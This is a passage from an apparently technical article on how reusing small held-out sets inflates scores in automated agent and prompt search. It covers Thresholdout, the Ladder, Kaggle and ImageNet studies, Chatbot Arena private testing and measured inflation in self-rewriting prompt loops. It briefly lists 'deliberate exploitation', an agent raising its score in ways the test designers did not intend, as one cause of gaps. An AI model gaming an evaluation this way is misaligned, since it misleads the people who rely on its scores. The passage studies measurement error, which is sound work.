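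1. It scores the candidate on both sets and calculates the gap between the two scores.
2. It compares the gap with T plus random noise.
3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training score.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-out score with a little noise added, and reduces the budget by one.

Once the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering. The noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a normal distribution. The program adds two noise terms to the threshold. It draws one, with scale 4σ, for every candidate and redraws the other, with scale 2σ, only after it reduces the budget. The noise on a returned held-out score has scale σ.

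Here is how three candidates might fare with T = 4 points, σ = 0.25 points and a budget of 2:

| Candidate | Training score | Held-out score | Gap | Noisy threshold | Returned score | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% | 60.0% | 2.0 | 3.5 | 62.0% | 2 |
| 2 | 71.0% | 61.0% | 10.0 | 5.2 | 60.7% | 1 |
| 3 | 66.0% | 61.5% | 4.5 | 5.2 | 66.0% | 1 |

Candidate 2 has overfitted the training set, so the program corrects its score and deducts from the budget. Candidate 3's gap is also above 4 points, but the noise happened to raise the threshold, so the designer receives an uncorrected 66%. Any answer can be wrong by about T, plus some noise.

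The noise makes the answers differentially private, which limits how far later candidates can overfit the held-out set. The designer learns almost nothing from a passed check, which returns a training score it could have calculated itself, so only failed checks use up the budget. *The Generic Holdout* objects that a reusable held-out set supports only about n² adaptive queries, but for Thresholdout this limit applies to failed checks, and the number of passed checks can grow exponentially with n.

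Dwork and colleagues also describe a one-sided version, which draws on the budget only when the training score is too high. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) describes another method, "Guess and Check", which makes a similar comparison but attaches a margin of error to every answer. It widens the margins to account for the number of possible histories of failed checks.

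### The demonstration in *Science*

Hardt, Dwork and four co-authors published a test of Thresholdout in *Science* in 2015. They generated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random variables and a yes-or-no label chosen by chance, and used half for training and half as the held-out set. Because the labels were unrelated to the variables, no classifier could be right about more than 50% of new points on average.

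Their simulated analyst measured how strongly each variable correlated with the label in the training set and in the held-out set. It kept the variables whose two correlations had the same sign and were both at least 1/√n in magnitude, which is one standard error. It then took the 500 of these with the strongest training correlations and gave each one a vote on the label. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both sets. The scores agreed because the analyst had used both sets to choose the variables. This is essentially the majority-vote attack, with variables in place of random guessers.

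With Thresholdout and T = 4 points, the classifier no longer overfitted the held-out set. A useless variable's correlations in the two sets usually differ by less than 4 points, so the program mostly returned training values, and the analyst learned little about the held-out set. The classifier still fitted chance patterns in the training set, but the program now estimated the classifier's accuracy to within about 4 points. In a second experiment, 20 variables carried a weak real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

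The experiment used less noise than the proof requires, and normal noise instead of Laplace noise. It therefore shows that practical settings can prevent a common mistake, but not that they would stop every attack. With 10,000 points in each set, T was almost six times the standard error of the gap between a classifier's two scores, so a classifier that had not overfitted was very unlikely to cause a false alarm.

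### The Ladder

A search that deploys one agent does not need an accurate score for every candidate. Blum and Hardt's Ladder therefore releases a new score only if a candidate beats the best score so far by more than a fixed step η. It rounds the new score to a multiple of η. For any other candidate, it repeats the old best score.

Suppose the step is 3 points and the best score is 60%. Candidates that score 58% and 62% both get the reply "60%", so the designer cannot tell which was better. A candidate that scores 64% gets the reply "63%", which becomes the new best.

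Blum and Hardt prove that with k candidates and n items, the released score stays within an error of order

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

of the true accuracy of the best candidate so far, even if the designer uses every reply to write the next candidate. The best score can rise by η at most about 1/η times, which limits the number of possible histories, and the description-length argument then gives the bound. Formally, the theorem limits the global winner's curse, but its proof also limits the leader's own inflation. It guarantees nothing about the scores of candidates that failed to take the lead, which is how the Ladder avoids the hardness results for programs that answer every query accurately.

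Choosing η in advance can be difficult, so Blum and Hardt also offer a parameter-free version. Its step is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation, across items, of the difference between the new candidate's results and the leader's. This amounts to a paired significance test at roughly the 15% level. They call it a heuristic because the test assumes the candidate does not depend on the items, and they do not correct for repeated testing.

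Blum and Hardt tested this version on data from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The Photo Quality Prediction contest used 3,600 items for its public leaderboard and 8,400 for the final ranking. When they rescored 1,785 submissions with the Ladder, only a few places in the top ten changed. The ordinary leaderboard had overfitted little in this contest, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm when there is little overfitting to correct. The evidence that it helps comes from their simulated majority-vote attack, which biased the Ladder's scores only slightly.

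*Climbing a shaky ladder* describes a better attack. Against the Ladder, random guesses soon stop beating the best score, so they stop producing useful feedback. But an attacker who already knows some of the answers can hold them back and add a few to each submission, so that its score keeps rising and the Ladder keeps releasing new scores. The parameter-free version reveals more, so it does even worse. The paper's remedy, the Shaky Ladder, adds noise to both the comparison and the released score, which reduces the error from order n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4), apart from logarithmic factors. A leaderboard that releases nearly exact scores cannot guarantee an error below about n^(−1/3) against every attack.

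Opening several accounts also weakens the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that with M accounts, the held-out set needs about M/ε³ items to keep the error within ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many items. Ten parallel searches on the same items, each with its own Ladder, would need ten times as many items as a single search.

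### The number of labels required

The table applies these guarantees to the running example. It gives the number of labels that would keep the error within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, for 30 candidates.

| Method | Ordinary labels | Complementary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates fixed in advance | 350 | 3,200 |
| One-bit replies, at most 5 new bests | 700 | 6,300 |
| Ladder, counting possible score histories | 4,200 | 55,000 |
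| Ladder, published formula | 30,000 | 870,000 |
| Thresholdout, budget of 5 | 6 million | 54 million |

The one-bit replies and the Ladder protect only the leading score. Much of the Ladder's published requirement comes from overcounting the possible histories. Counting only the rising sequences of scores that 30 candidates could produce, as in the row above the Ladder's, cuts the requirement to about a seventh for ordinary labels.

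Thresholdout's proof requires noise small enough to keep every answer accurate, and a held-out set large enough that this noise still hides the influence of any single item. Meeting both conditions takes millions of items. Dwork and colleagues say the proof's parameter values are not meant for direct use, so the table overstates what a practical version would need.

Even a practical version fails with 88 labels. Suppose the training and held-out sets each have 88 complementary labels, and a candidate with 45% accuracy has not overfitted either set. The gap between its two scores has a standard error of 17.5 points, so it exceeds 4 points by chance 82% of the time. With ordinary labels from an answer key, it does so 59% of the time. In both cases, false alarms would soon exhaust the budget. Each set would need about 15,000 complementary labels, or 2,800 ordinary ones, for a 4-point threshold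 to equal three standard errors of the gap. Raising the threshold to 52 points would also prevent most false alarms, but the program would then approve a winner whose score was inflated by 25 points.

The Ladder has a similar difficulty. If errors in the weak labels are independent, the step in the parameter-free version would be about 17 points, compared with 5 for an answer key and moderately similar candidates. A candidate that is truly 10 points better than the leader would clear the step only about a third of the time with weak labels and about 80% of the time with an answer key. A candidate that is no better than the leader would clear it 16% of the time in both cases. These figures assume that the leader's score is not inflated, and inflation would make real improvements even harder to recognise.

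Bertran and colleagues found that coarse feedback, in their case one-bit replies, doesn't have to slow a search down when the held-out set is large. But with 88 weak labels, a single "no" gives very little information about whether a design is worth developing.

### Hiding a set and looking rarely

For a small project, the simplest protection is to keep a set hidden and score only the final agent on it. Testing three finalists on it and keeping the best tends to inflate the winner's score. If the three are equally good and their errors are independent, that score will be 10.5 points too high on average with 88 weak labels, or 4.5 points with an answer key.

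Repeatedly checking scores on a small held-out set is risky even when the scores appear precise. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) describes a competition entry that its developers tuned on a public leaderboard of 103 ultrasound images. They could measure the effect of each change to five decimal places, but only changes that moved the score by more than about 0.01 tended to hold up on the private images. A safeguard built from the same 103 images did not help. The 0.01 cut-off applies only to this entry and its scoring rule, but the pattern fits the theory that large real improvements stand out from the noise, while small measured improvements may be only noise.

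### Rotating and generating items

Fresh items remove the extra bias from adaptive reuse without any special program. Suppose a search produces 30 candidates in three batches of ten and scores each batch on 88 new questions. It needs 264 labels in total, far fewer than any guarantee in the table requires. No candidate's design can depend on the questions used to score it, so the formulas for fixed candidates apply to every batch.

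Rotating the held-out set does not remove the ordinary noise or selection bias. With weak labels, the best of ten equally good candidates would still score 19 points too high. The incumbent also has to be rescored on each new set, because the questions behind its old score may have been easier. Replacing the questions for every candidate would take 2,640 labels and make comparisons less reliable, since one candidate could get an easier set than another.

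Benchmark designers can also keep items in reserve. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal knowledge, has a hidden test set of 500 items and a public validation set of 498. Another 672 items are held in reserve, enough to replace the test set once if it leaks. A leak is easier to notice than gradual overfitting, so a search team would do better to schedule replacements in advance, for example after a fixed number of tests.

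Some benchmarks generate new items automatically by filling templates with random content. Truong, Wang and colleagues describe this as the most private approach in current use in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*. An agent cannot pass such a test by memorising old answers, but a long search can still produce agents that handle the templates well and other questions badly. The method also requires a program that can work out the right answers, and people who resort to weak labels rarely have one.

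### Public and private parts

A common compromise is to publish some items for development and hide the rest. In Kaggle contests, participants see public scores throughout, while a hidden set decides the final ranking. This works as long as the hidden scores do not influence later submissions.

Splitting a benchmark into public and private parts also allows a check for overfitting, since an agent tuned to the public items should do worse on the private ones. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, found no sign of overfitting. Across 47 model configurations, public and private ability estimates had a correlation of about 0.97, and the typical difference between them was well below the standard error.

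A gap can have other causes, however. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) tests how well models use software tools, with 500 public and 500 private tasks. Most models did better on the public tasks, by up to 9.6 points. The average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and 4.8 for Anthropic's, while one model, Kimi K2.5, did slightly better on the private tasks. Part of the gap may exist because the public tasks are easier. The differences between developers are more suspicious, because all the models faced the same two sets, but the paper treats them as a reason to investigate, not as proof of contamination. *NitiBench+* is less cautious and concludes that a model with a validation score far above its test score must have seen the validation items.

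*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists three possible reasons for such a gap in its simulation of competing AI developers. A model may have memorised public items. Its developers may have trained it on the general format of the test, which is legitimate. Or the hidden items may test a different mix of skills.

How well organisers can tell these explanations apart depends on how they choose the public part. *NitiBench+* draws its test and validation items in the same way and ensures that no question appears in both. In *IPO Finance Agent* (2026), 70 of the 1,000 questions are public, and all 70 concern SpaceX's stock-market filing, so a difference between public and private scores could come from the subject alone.

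*Code4Scene* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build 3D scenes, takes a third approach. Its designers chose public cases whose average scores would match those on the full suite. They later removed 12 cases, leaving 83 public and 87 private. Matching makes the public scores more representative, but any close agreement is then partly a result of how the cases were chosen. Agents not used to choose the cases would provide a better test.

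### How much of a benchmark to disclose

Hiding test items protects a score but makes it harder for outsiders to check. Truong and colleagues suggest keeping a benchmark's questions, answers and scoring thresholds private while publishing what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. Their model is the SAT, the American college admission test, whose live questions are secret but whose specifications and validation studies are published. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) similarly proposes requiring benchmarks that regulators rely on to come with disclosure of where the items came from, who wrote the hardest ones and whether anyone has tested for contamination, but not of the live items.

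*LLM Olympiad* (2026) argues for a sealed exam but notes that a closed benchmark does not stop developers from testing many versions privately and announcing only the good results. Users of a closed benchmark also cannot easily find out why a score changed. Combining public and private sets improves access, but developers may still tune their systems too closely to the type of task.

Held-out questions can also leak through normal use. Truong and colleagues point out that testing a model through an online interface sends every question to the provider, which may store the questions and later train on them. Agent search multiplies this exposure because scoring 30 candidates on 88 questions takes 2,640 runs, and each run may call the model several times. A team that wants to keep its final held-out set secret should therefore run it on a model the team hosts itself, or get the provider to agree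 not to keep the questions.

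## Why have public machine-learning leaderboards overfitted so little?

Researchers have reused some public test sets for a decade, and studies that looked for overfitting found little of it, even though adaptive reuse can in theory quickly ruin a test set. Most of the reasons for the low overfitting are weaker or missing in a search that scores 30 agents on 88 weakly labelled questions.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

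Researchers use CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs, to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined whether years of reuse had inflated the scores. They repeated the original procedures as closely as they could to build new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, then tested models from the previous decade on them.

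Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the old one, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set. But the models' ranking hardly changed, and the better models usually lost less. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while one of the weakest fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each point gained on the old test set went with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set. If the later gains had come from tuning to the old test images, the later models should have lost the most.

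Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. To test this, they built three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of photographs. The versions differed in how many crowd workers agreed that a photograph showed the right object. Compared with the original set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version with the least agreement, 3.2 points lower on the middle one and 2.1 points higher on the one with the most.

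The slopes above 1 are weaker evidence than they seem, because a harder test set spreads out models that were close to 100% on the old one. A simple model that Recht and colleagues propose shows why. Suppose a classifier with skill s is right about an image of difficulty τ with probability Φ(s − τ), and difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its accuracy is then

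Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

Raising μ lowers Φ⁻¹(accuracy) by the same amount for every classifier. On this scale, the best CIFAR-10 model and the weak one both drop by 0.45, so a uniform increase in difficulty can explain the slope of 1.7 by itself, with no sign that the better model had overfitted more. On ImageNet, the best model drops by 0.36 and the much older AlexNet by 0.31. That difference equals about 1.5 points of accuracy, not much more than the new test set's margin of error, so slight overfitting is possible.

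Recht and colleagues also point out that their design cannot detect overfitting that inflates every model's score equally. Detecting it would require a second test set drawn together with the first and kept hidden for years.

### Public and final scores on Kaggle

Kaggle contests come close to this design, because the organisers usually split the test items at random into a public set and a private one. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) compared the two scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each, focusing on the 34 scored by plain accuracy. In all but one of these 34, private accuracy rose roughly in step with public accuracy. For most contests, the average gap between the two was within 2 points, and negative gaps were about as common as positive ones.

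The top submissions showed a little more overfitting. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, which had 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public items, the top tenth of submissions scored about 1 point higher on the public set than on the private set. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than half a point between sets this large, so some overfitting is likely. But it was far less than the majority-vote attack could produce in theory. With that many scores on yes-or-no questions, the attack could raise a random guesser's public score from 50% to about 64%.

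Five of the 34 contests had larger average gaps. In one, the organisers had not split the data at random. In another, all of the roughly 4,000 brain recordings came from seven people. The other three had small test sets, which Roelofs and colleagues list as 90 public and 210 private items, 209 of each, and 400 public and 100 private. They treat all five as outliers rather than examples of adaptive overfitting. This is reasonable for a study of typical contests, but a public set of 90 items is almost the same size as the running example's selection set. For accuracy contests, they recommend at least about 10,000 test items.

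The contest with the most submissions, 35,247, could be an important exception. It showed no visible overfitting, but the paper's main text lists 249,344 items in its public set, while the appendix lists 696. If the smaller figure is correct, the lack of visible overfitting is the most surprising result in the study.

Average gaps can also hide overfitting by individual teams. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a team in a 2014 contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson that adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public ranking but finished eighth. Its public score also had a sharp peak with no counterpart in its private score, which is better evidence of overfitting than the fall in rank, because noise can easily reorder entries with nearly equal scores. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old Kaggle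 contests, compares the agents with the private rankings because submissions sometimes overfit the public ones.

### Choosing among 30 configurations on the test set

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of deliberately choosing a model by its test score. In each run, they trained 30 versions of a model with randomly drawn settings, such as the learning rate, then picked one version by its validation score and one by its test score. They did this 30 times for each of eight model designs on each of five datasets, training 36,000 models in total.

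They measure the difference between the two chosen versions' test scores. The validation and test sets were the same size and drawn in the same way, so both methods pick equally good models on average, and the average difference is how much choosing on the test set inflates the winner's test score. The table compares this inflation with the prediction for 30 equally good candidates with independent errors, given by e × κ_m.

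| Dataset | Test items | Measured inflation | Prediction for equal candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 11,040 | 0.1–0.2 points | 0.4–0.5 points |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 1,763 | 0.2–0.9 points | 1.7–1.9 points |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 750 | 1.0–1.6 points | 2.6–2.9 points |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 736 | 0.7–1.6 points | 3.6–3.8 points |
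| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 509 | 1.3–2.8 points | 4.0–4.5 points |

The measured inflation was lower than predicted because the versions differed in quality and shared many mistakes. But it was still more than ten times as large on the smallest test set as on the largest.

When Fregonara and colleagues tuned all eight designs on the test set, the ranking stayed the same on three datasets, and one neighbouring pair swapped places on each of the other two. But when they tuned only one design on the test set and the others on validation data, that design overtook a rival in 18 of 40 cases. Rankings are therefore reliable only if everyone tunes the same way. They also cite a 2026 audit in which a single model deliberately tuned on the test set reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting how drugs behave in the body.

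Because the settings were drawn at random, no version depended on earlier scores. These experiments therefore measure ordinary selection bias, not adaptive reuse. A search that uses earlier scores to choose new settings could overfit more.

### Similar models, many classes and cautious analysts

Besides large test sets, researchers have suggested several reasons why adaptive reuse does less harm than it could. One is that the models on a leaderboard resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%.

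For two models with the average accuracy of 75.6%, agreement of 85% means their patterns of right and wrong answers have a correlation of about 0.59. By the earlier formula for shared errors, this correlation reduces the inflation in the top score among many equally good models by 36%. Mania and colleagues also found 97.5% agreement among 20 models from an automated search over network designs. These models were about 97% accurate, so the correlation was again about 0.6.

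Similarity has a larger effect on how many models researchers can safely test. For up to 257,397 models fixed in advance, the ordinary union bound guarantees with 95% confidence that every model's score on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images is within 1 point of its true accuracy. Using the measured similarity raises this limit about fourfold. If every model gets the same easy images right and makes independent mistakes on the rest, the limit is about 100 million.

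Candidate agents built on the same language model are probably similar too, but weak labels would remove much of the benefit of that similarity, as in the earlier example of shared errors.

The number of classes may also help explain the low overfitting. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt showed that attacks need more scores when each item has more plausible answers, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. This cannot be the main reason, since Kaggle contests with only two classes, such as telling dogs from cats, also showed little overfitting. Questions with four options would get limited protection from this effect.

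People may also adapt less than the theory allows. In a 2019 paper on "natural analysts", Zrnic and Hardt proved better guarantees for analysts who can make only limited use of results from long ago. That limit does not fit Meta Agent Search well, because its designer model reads the entire archive before writing each new agent. Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers unintentionally follow something like the Ladder, because they pay attention mainly to new records. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) examines whether this kind of protection still works when a benchmark has many notions of "best", as collections of language-model tasks do.

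These explanations are compatible with each other. Recht and colleagues found little evidence in their own data to favour one over another.

### Short descriptions and AI research agents

Arora and Zhang proposed another explanation in 2021. They imagine an expert who knows the field but nothing learned from the test set since its release, and they estimate a model's overfitting from the length of the description this expert would need to rebuild it. If a few lines are enough, the model cannot contain much information about particular test items.

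Bertran and colleagues tested this idea with AI agents, which, unlike human researchers, can start again with no memory of earlier work. On each of eight machine-learning tasks, an "explorer" agent repeatedly changed a training program and received a validation score for each version. Whenever a version set a new best score, a second agent summarised the strategy in at most 32 tokens. A third agent, the "reproducer", then tried to rebuild the model from the summary and the training data, without access to the validation data or the explorer's code or notes.

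The reproducers given 32-token summaries came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and doubling the summary to 64 tokens did not change the success rate. In a language-modelling example, 16 tokens were enough but 8 were not. Reproducers without a summary did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries carried useful information.

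One-bit feedback worked as well as full scores, so the agents also needed little information from the validation set. With 5,000 validation items and the limits given earlier, the one-bit method's 95% interval widened from ±2.4 points for the first new best score to ±4.7 points for the seventh. A tighter formula for classification gave intervals of ±0.6 to ±2.5 points across five tasks, some with more validation items. Validation and held-out accuracy actually differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points.

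These results fit the explanation from short descriptions, but they do not show that it is the main one. Validation sets this large left little room to overfit. Even the majority-vote attack would gain only about 2 points from 50 scores on 5,000 yes-or-no items. The guarantee for a 32-token summary is also much looser than the observed gaps, with a margin of about 20 points for 5,000 items and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

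Bertran and colleagues also checked whether results that depend on overfitting fail to reproduce. Of the 102 models from the experiment in which explorers could read the validation items, 38 had overfitted by more than 10%. The researchers gave reproducers 128-token summaries of all 102 models and flagged a model whenever the explorer's validation result was more than 5% better than the reproducer's. This test flagged all 38 overfitted models, a sensitivity of 100%, and 6 of the other 64, a specificity of 91%.

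This test is good at detecting explorers that trained on the validation items, since a reproducer without those items cannot copy the advantage. It is less suited to detecting ordinary selection bias. For a model with 90% accuracy, the 5% threshold is 4.5 points, so smaller inflation would usually go unnoticed. In the running example, the difference between two independent weak scores has a standard error of 17.5 points, so it would often exceed a threshold of a few points by chance.

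### Language-model leaderboards

The Kaggle data include losing submissions as well as winning ones, but some newer leaderboards let developers hide the losing ones. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking visitors to compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of its data, found that developers could test several private versions of a model at once without having to publish them all. Some developers used private testing much more than others, and Meta used it just before releasing its Llama 4 models. The audit suggests that only certain developers knew private testing was possible. It also used simulations to argue that such testing could explain why the top-ranked model sometimes changed so quickly.

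LMArena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, replied that a developer who submits more models for testing is not treating other developers unfairly. But selection bias arises even if every developer has the same opportunity. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions, each of which receives 3,000 votes and truly wins half of its comparisons. The standard error of each win rate is 0.9 percentage points, so the highest observed win rate will be about 1.4 percentage points too high on average. That is worth about 10 points on the Elo rating scale and could change the order of closely matched models.

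The bias disappears if the published rating uses only votes cast after the developer has chosen a version. If the rating also includes the earlier votes, the bias halves once the chosen version has received another 3,000 votes. Testing more versions can also find one that is truly better, so a higher rating after private testing may not be due entirely to luck.

Language models may also have seen the test items during training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for these items substantially lowered some models' scores and changed the ranking. Prior exposure to test items makes the favourable results from older image benchmarks less relevant to language-model agents, although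 it is a separate problem from selection bias.

### Why small test sets are different

Suppose researchers use an answer key to score 1,000 models on 10,000 items, and each model has a true accuracy of 90%. The standard error is 0.3 points and κ_1000 is 3.24, so the winner's score is about 1 point too high on average. In the running example, the best of only 30 equal agents scores about 25 points too high. The table changes one condition at a time, assuming independent errors and candidates fixed in advance.

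| Condition changed | Standard error | Winner's inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 models, 90% accuracy, 10,000 items, answer key | 0.3 points | 1.0 points |
| 30 candidates instead of 1,000 | 0.3 points | 0.6 points |
| 88 items instead of 10,000 | 3.2 points | 6.5 points |
| 45% accuracy instead of 90% | 5.3 points | 10.8 points |
| Complementary labels instead of an answer key | 12.4 points | 25.3 points |

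The smaller test set makes the largest difference, increasing the inflation more than tenfold. Weak labels then more than double it.

Real candidates would usually have less inflation than this, as they did in Fregonara and colleagues' experiments. On the smallest test set there, which had 509 items, scores were inflated by 1.3 to 2.8 points. If inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, the same models' scores would be inflated by about 3 to 7 points on 88 items with an answer key. The true figure would probably be somewhat higher, because real differences between models matter less when scores are noisier.

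The running example also lacks the stable rankings of large benchmarks. On ImageNet, the models that Recht and colleagues tested had accuracies between 21% and 83%, and a typical standard error on the original 50,000 images was 0.2 points. Noise this small could reorder only models that were almost equally good. In the running example, the candidates' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points and their weak scores have a standard error of 12.4 points, so a new set of 88 questions could easily produce a different winner.

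## How large is the gap in automated agent design today?

Researchers have now measured the gap between selection-set scores and held-out results in several kinds of automated search. It ranges from about zero to more than 20 percentage points, and it can have four causes:

- **Noise:** the winner was merely lucky on the selection set.
- **Adaptive overfitting:** later candidates have come to fit the reused questions.
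- **Distribution shift:** the new questions differ in kind from the selection questions, so even an agent that nobody selected could do worse on them.
- **Deliberate exploitation:** an agent raises its score in a way that the designers of the test did not intend.

Scoring on more questions reduces noise but not distribution shift, so it matters which of the two causes the gap. Yin and colleagues do not report validation scores for the winners of their weakly supervised searches, so the gap in those searches cannot be calculated. The measurements below come from searches that used answer keys or other automatic scores.

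### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang made the most direct measurements of the gap in October 2026. In their main study, a small Qwen2.5 language model answered questions using a written instruction that started as a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the same model read the current instruction and four questions it had got wrong, then wrote four new versions. The loop scored these on a fixed selection set and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. They wrote down their hypotheses before the runs, repeated each setting eight times and scored the final instructions on 600 held-out questions from the same source.

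The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The table gives average results in percentage points for selection sets of n = 16, 64 and 256 questions. True gain is the held-out gain over the starting instruction.

| Model and task | Inflation, n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 256 | True gain, n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 256 |
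|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

The runs with 16 questions are the closest real counterpart to the running example, because the example's 88 complementary labels carry about as much information as 16 ordinary ones. The inflation in those runs was 13 to 20 points, somewhat below the 25 points calculated for 30 equally good candidates with independent errors.

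The size of the inflation is a poor indicator of whether a search has worked. With 16 questions, inflation was similar on TREC, where the instructions actually improved by about 14 points, and on Banking77, where they did not improve.

A larger selection set led to better instructions on TREC, raising the gain by 10.5 points for the 1.5B model and 6.4 for the 7B model, probably because less noisy scores let the loop detect smaller improvements. The 1.5B model's eight runs accepted 46 rewrites with 256 selection questions, compared with 22 rewrites with 16 questions. On GSM8K, the larger set added only 1.6 points to the gain, with a standard error of 2.2. There may have been little room for improvement, since no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points there. GSM8K results were also less repeatable. Rerunning the same starting instruction changed the outcome on up to 9.8% of the questions.

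Distribution shift cannot explain these gaps, because the held-out questions were drawn at random from the same pools. Exploitation is also unlikely, since each candidate was only an instruction of at most 180 words and a fixed program checked the answers. The remaining explanations are noise and adaptive overfitting.

Noise alone could produce gaps of this size. Each run scored about 80 candidates. On GSM8K, where the starting instruction is about 63% accurate, the formula for 80 equally good candidates with independent errors gives inflation of 29, 15 and 7 points for the three set sizes. The measured inflation was 20, 12 and 5 points. Real candidates share many mistakes and differ in quality, which lowers inflation, so some adaptive overfitting may also have occurred, but it is not needed to explain the gaps.

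In Hu and Tang's earlier, exploratory runs, the four failed questions that the model saw in each round came from the selection set itself, not from a separate pool as in the main study. Seeing selection questions should make overfitting easier. With 16 questions, the incumbent's inflation minus the starting instruction's, averaged over the last ten rounds, was 16.5 points in the exploratory runs and 13.6 in the main study. The difference is no larger than its standard error of about 3 points. With 64 questions, the averages were almost identical, at 7.3 and 7.2. The two studies also differed in their mix of models and tasks, so this is only rough evidence.

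These small models did not use the failed questions to reach a perfect score, although a designer can do so in theory. This may be because the prompt called for an instruction that works on the task in general. A more capable designer that writes code would have more scope to overfit.

### Stronger models and better starting points

A stronger designer found larger gains but did not reduce the inflation. When a 14B model wrote instructions for the 1.5B model, the true gain on TREC rose to between 26 and 33 points. Inflation was still 22 points with 16 questions and fell to about zero with 256.

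Hu and Tang also tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, which wrote and followed its own instructions. Starting from a one-sentence instruction, it gained 37 to 39 points on TREC whatever the size of the selection set. Nearly all of that gain came from the first rewrite, which improved the score so much that even 16 questions were enough to detect it.

The results were different when the same model started from a competent instruction that it had written in an earlier run. With 16 selection questions, the average reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the held-out changes were −1.5 and +0.2 points. With 256 questions, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang added the second half of these runs after seeing the results of the first, so they treat the combined significance tests as exploratory.

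Small selection sets become less useful as agents improve, because the noise in the scores stays about the same while the remaining improvements get smaller.

### How well the noise formula fits

Hu and Tang tested the formula for the real part of a winner's lead on runs in which they had scored every candidate on the 600 held-out questions. They split these questions 200 times, picked each round's best rewrite on one part and measured its lead on the other. The share of the lead that remained differed from the predicted share by an average of 0.06 when they assumed normally distributed quality, and by 0.03 when they used the actual distribution. With 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the lead remained, depending on the model and task. The predictions used quality estimates from the same runs, so the test shows that the formula has the right form, but not that anyone could have predicted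 the results in advance.

A harder test used quality estimates from a separate pilot study. It covered rewrites that the loops in the main study had accepted, so the prediction included the extra bias from accepting only positive measured gains. The table compares how much the measured gains overstated the true gains, in percentage points.

| Questions | First-round rewrites, predicted | Measured | Rewrites that replaced an earlier winner, predicted | Measured |
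|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.7 | 5.2 |
| 64 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 256 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

For first-round rewrites, the predicted and measured values agreed well on average but sometimes differed widely in individual settings. With 16 questions, the predicted value for Banking77 was 7.0 points and the measured value was 12.9, while for the smaller model on TREC the prediction was 5.9 and the measured value was 1.9. Each of these measured values is an average over only four to six rewrites.

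The formula assumes fresh questions, so it was not expected to fit later rounds. In those rounds it predicted about twice the overstatement that occurred, probably because the incumbent's luck on the reused questions counted against each new rewrite. Total inflation still grew. With 16 questions, it rose from 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 13.6 in the last ten.

### Two prompt optimizers

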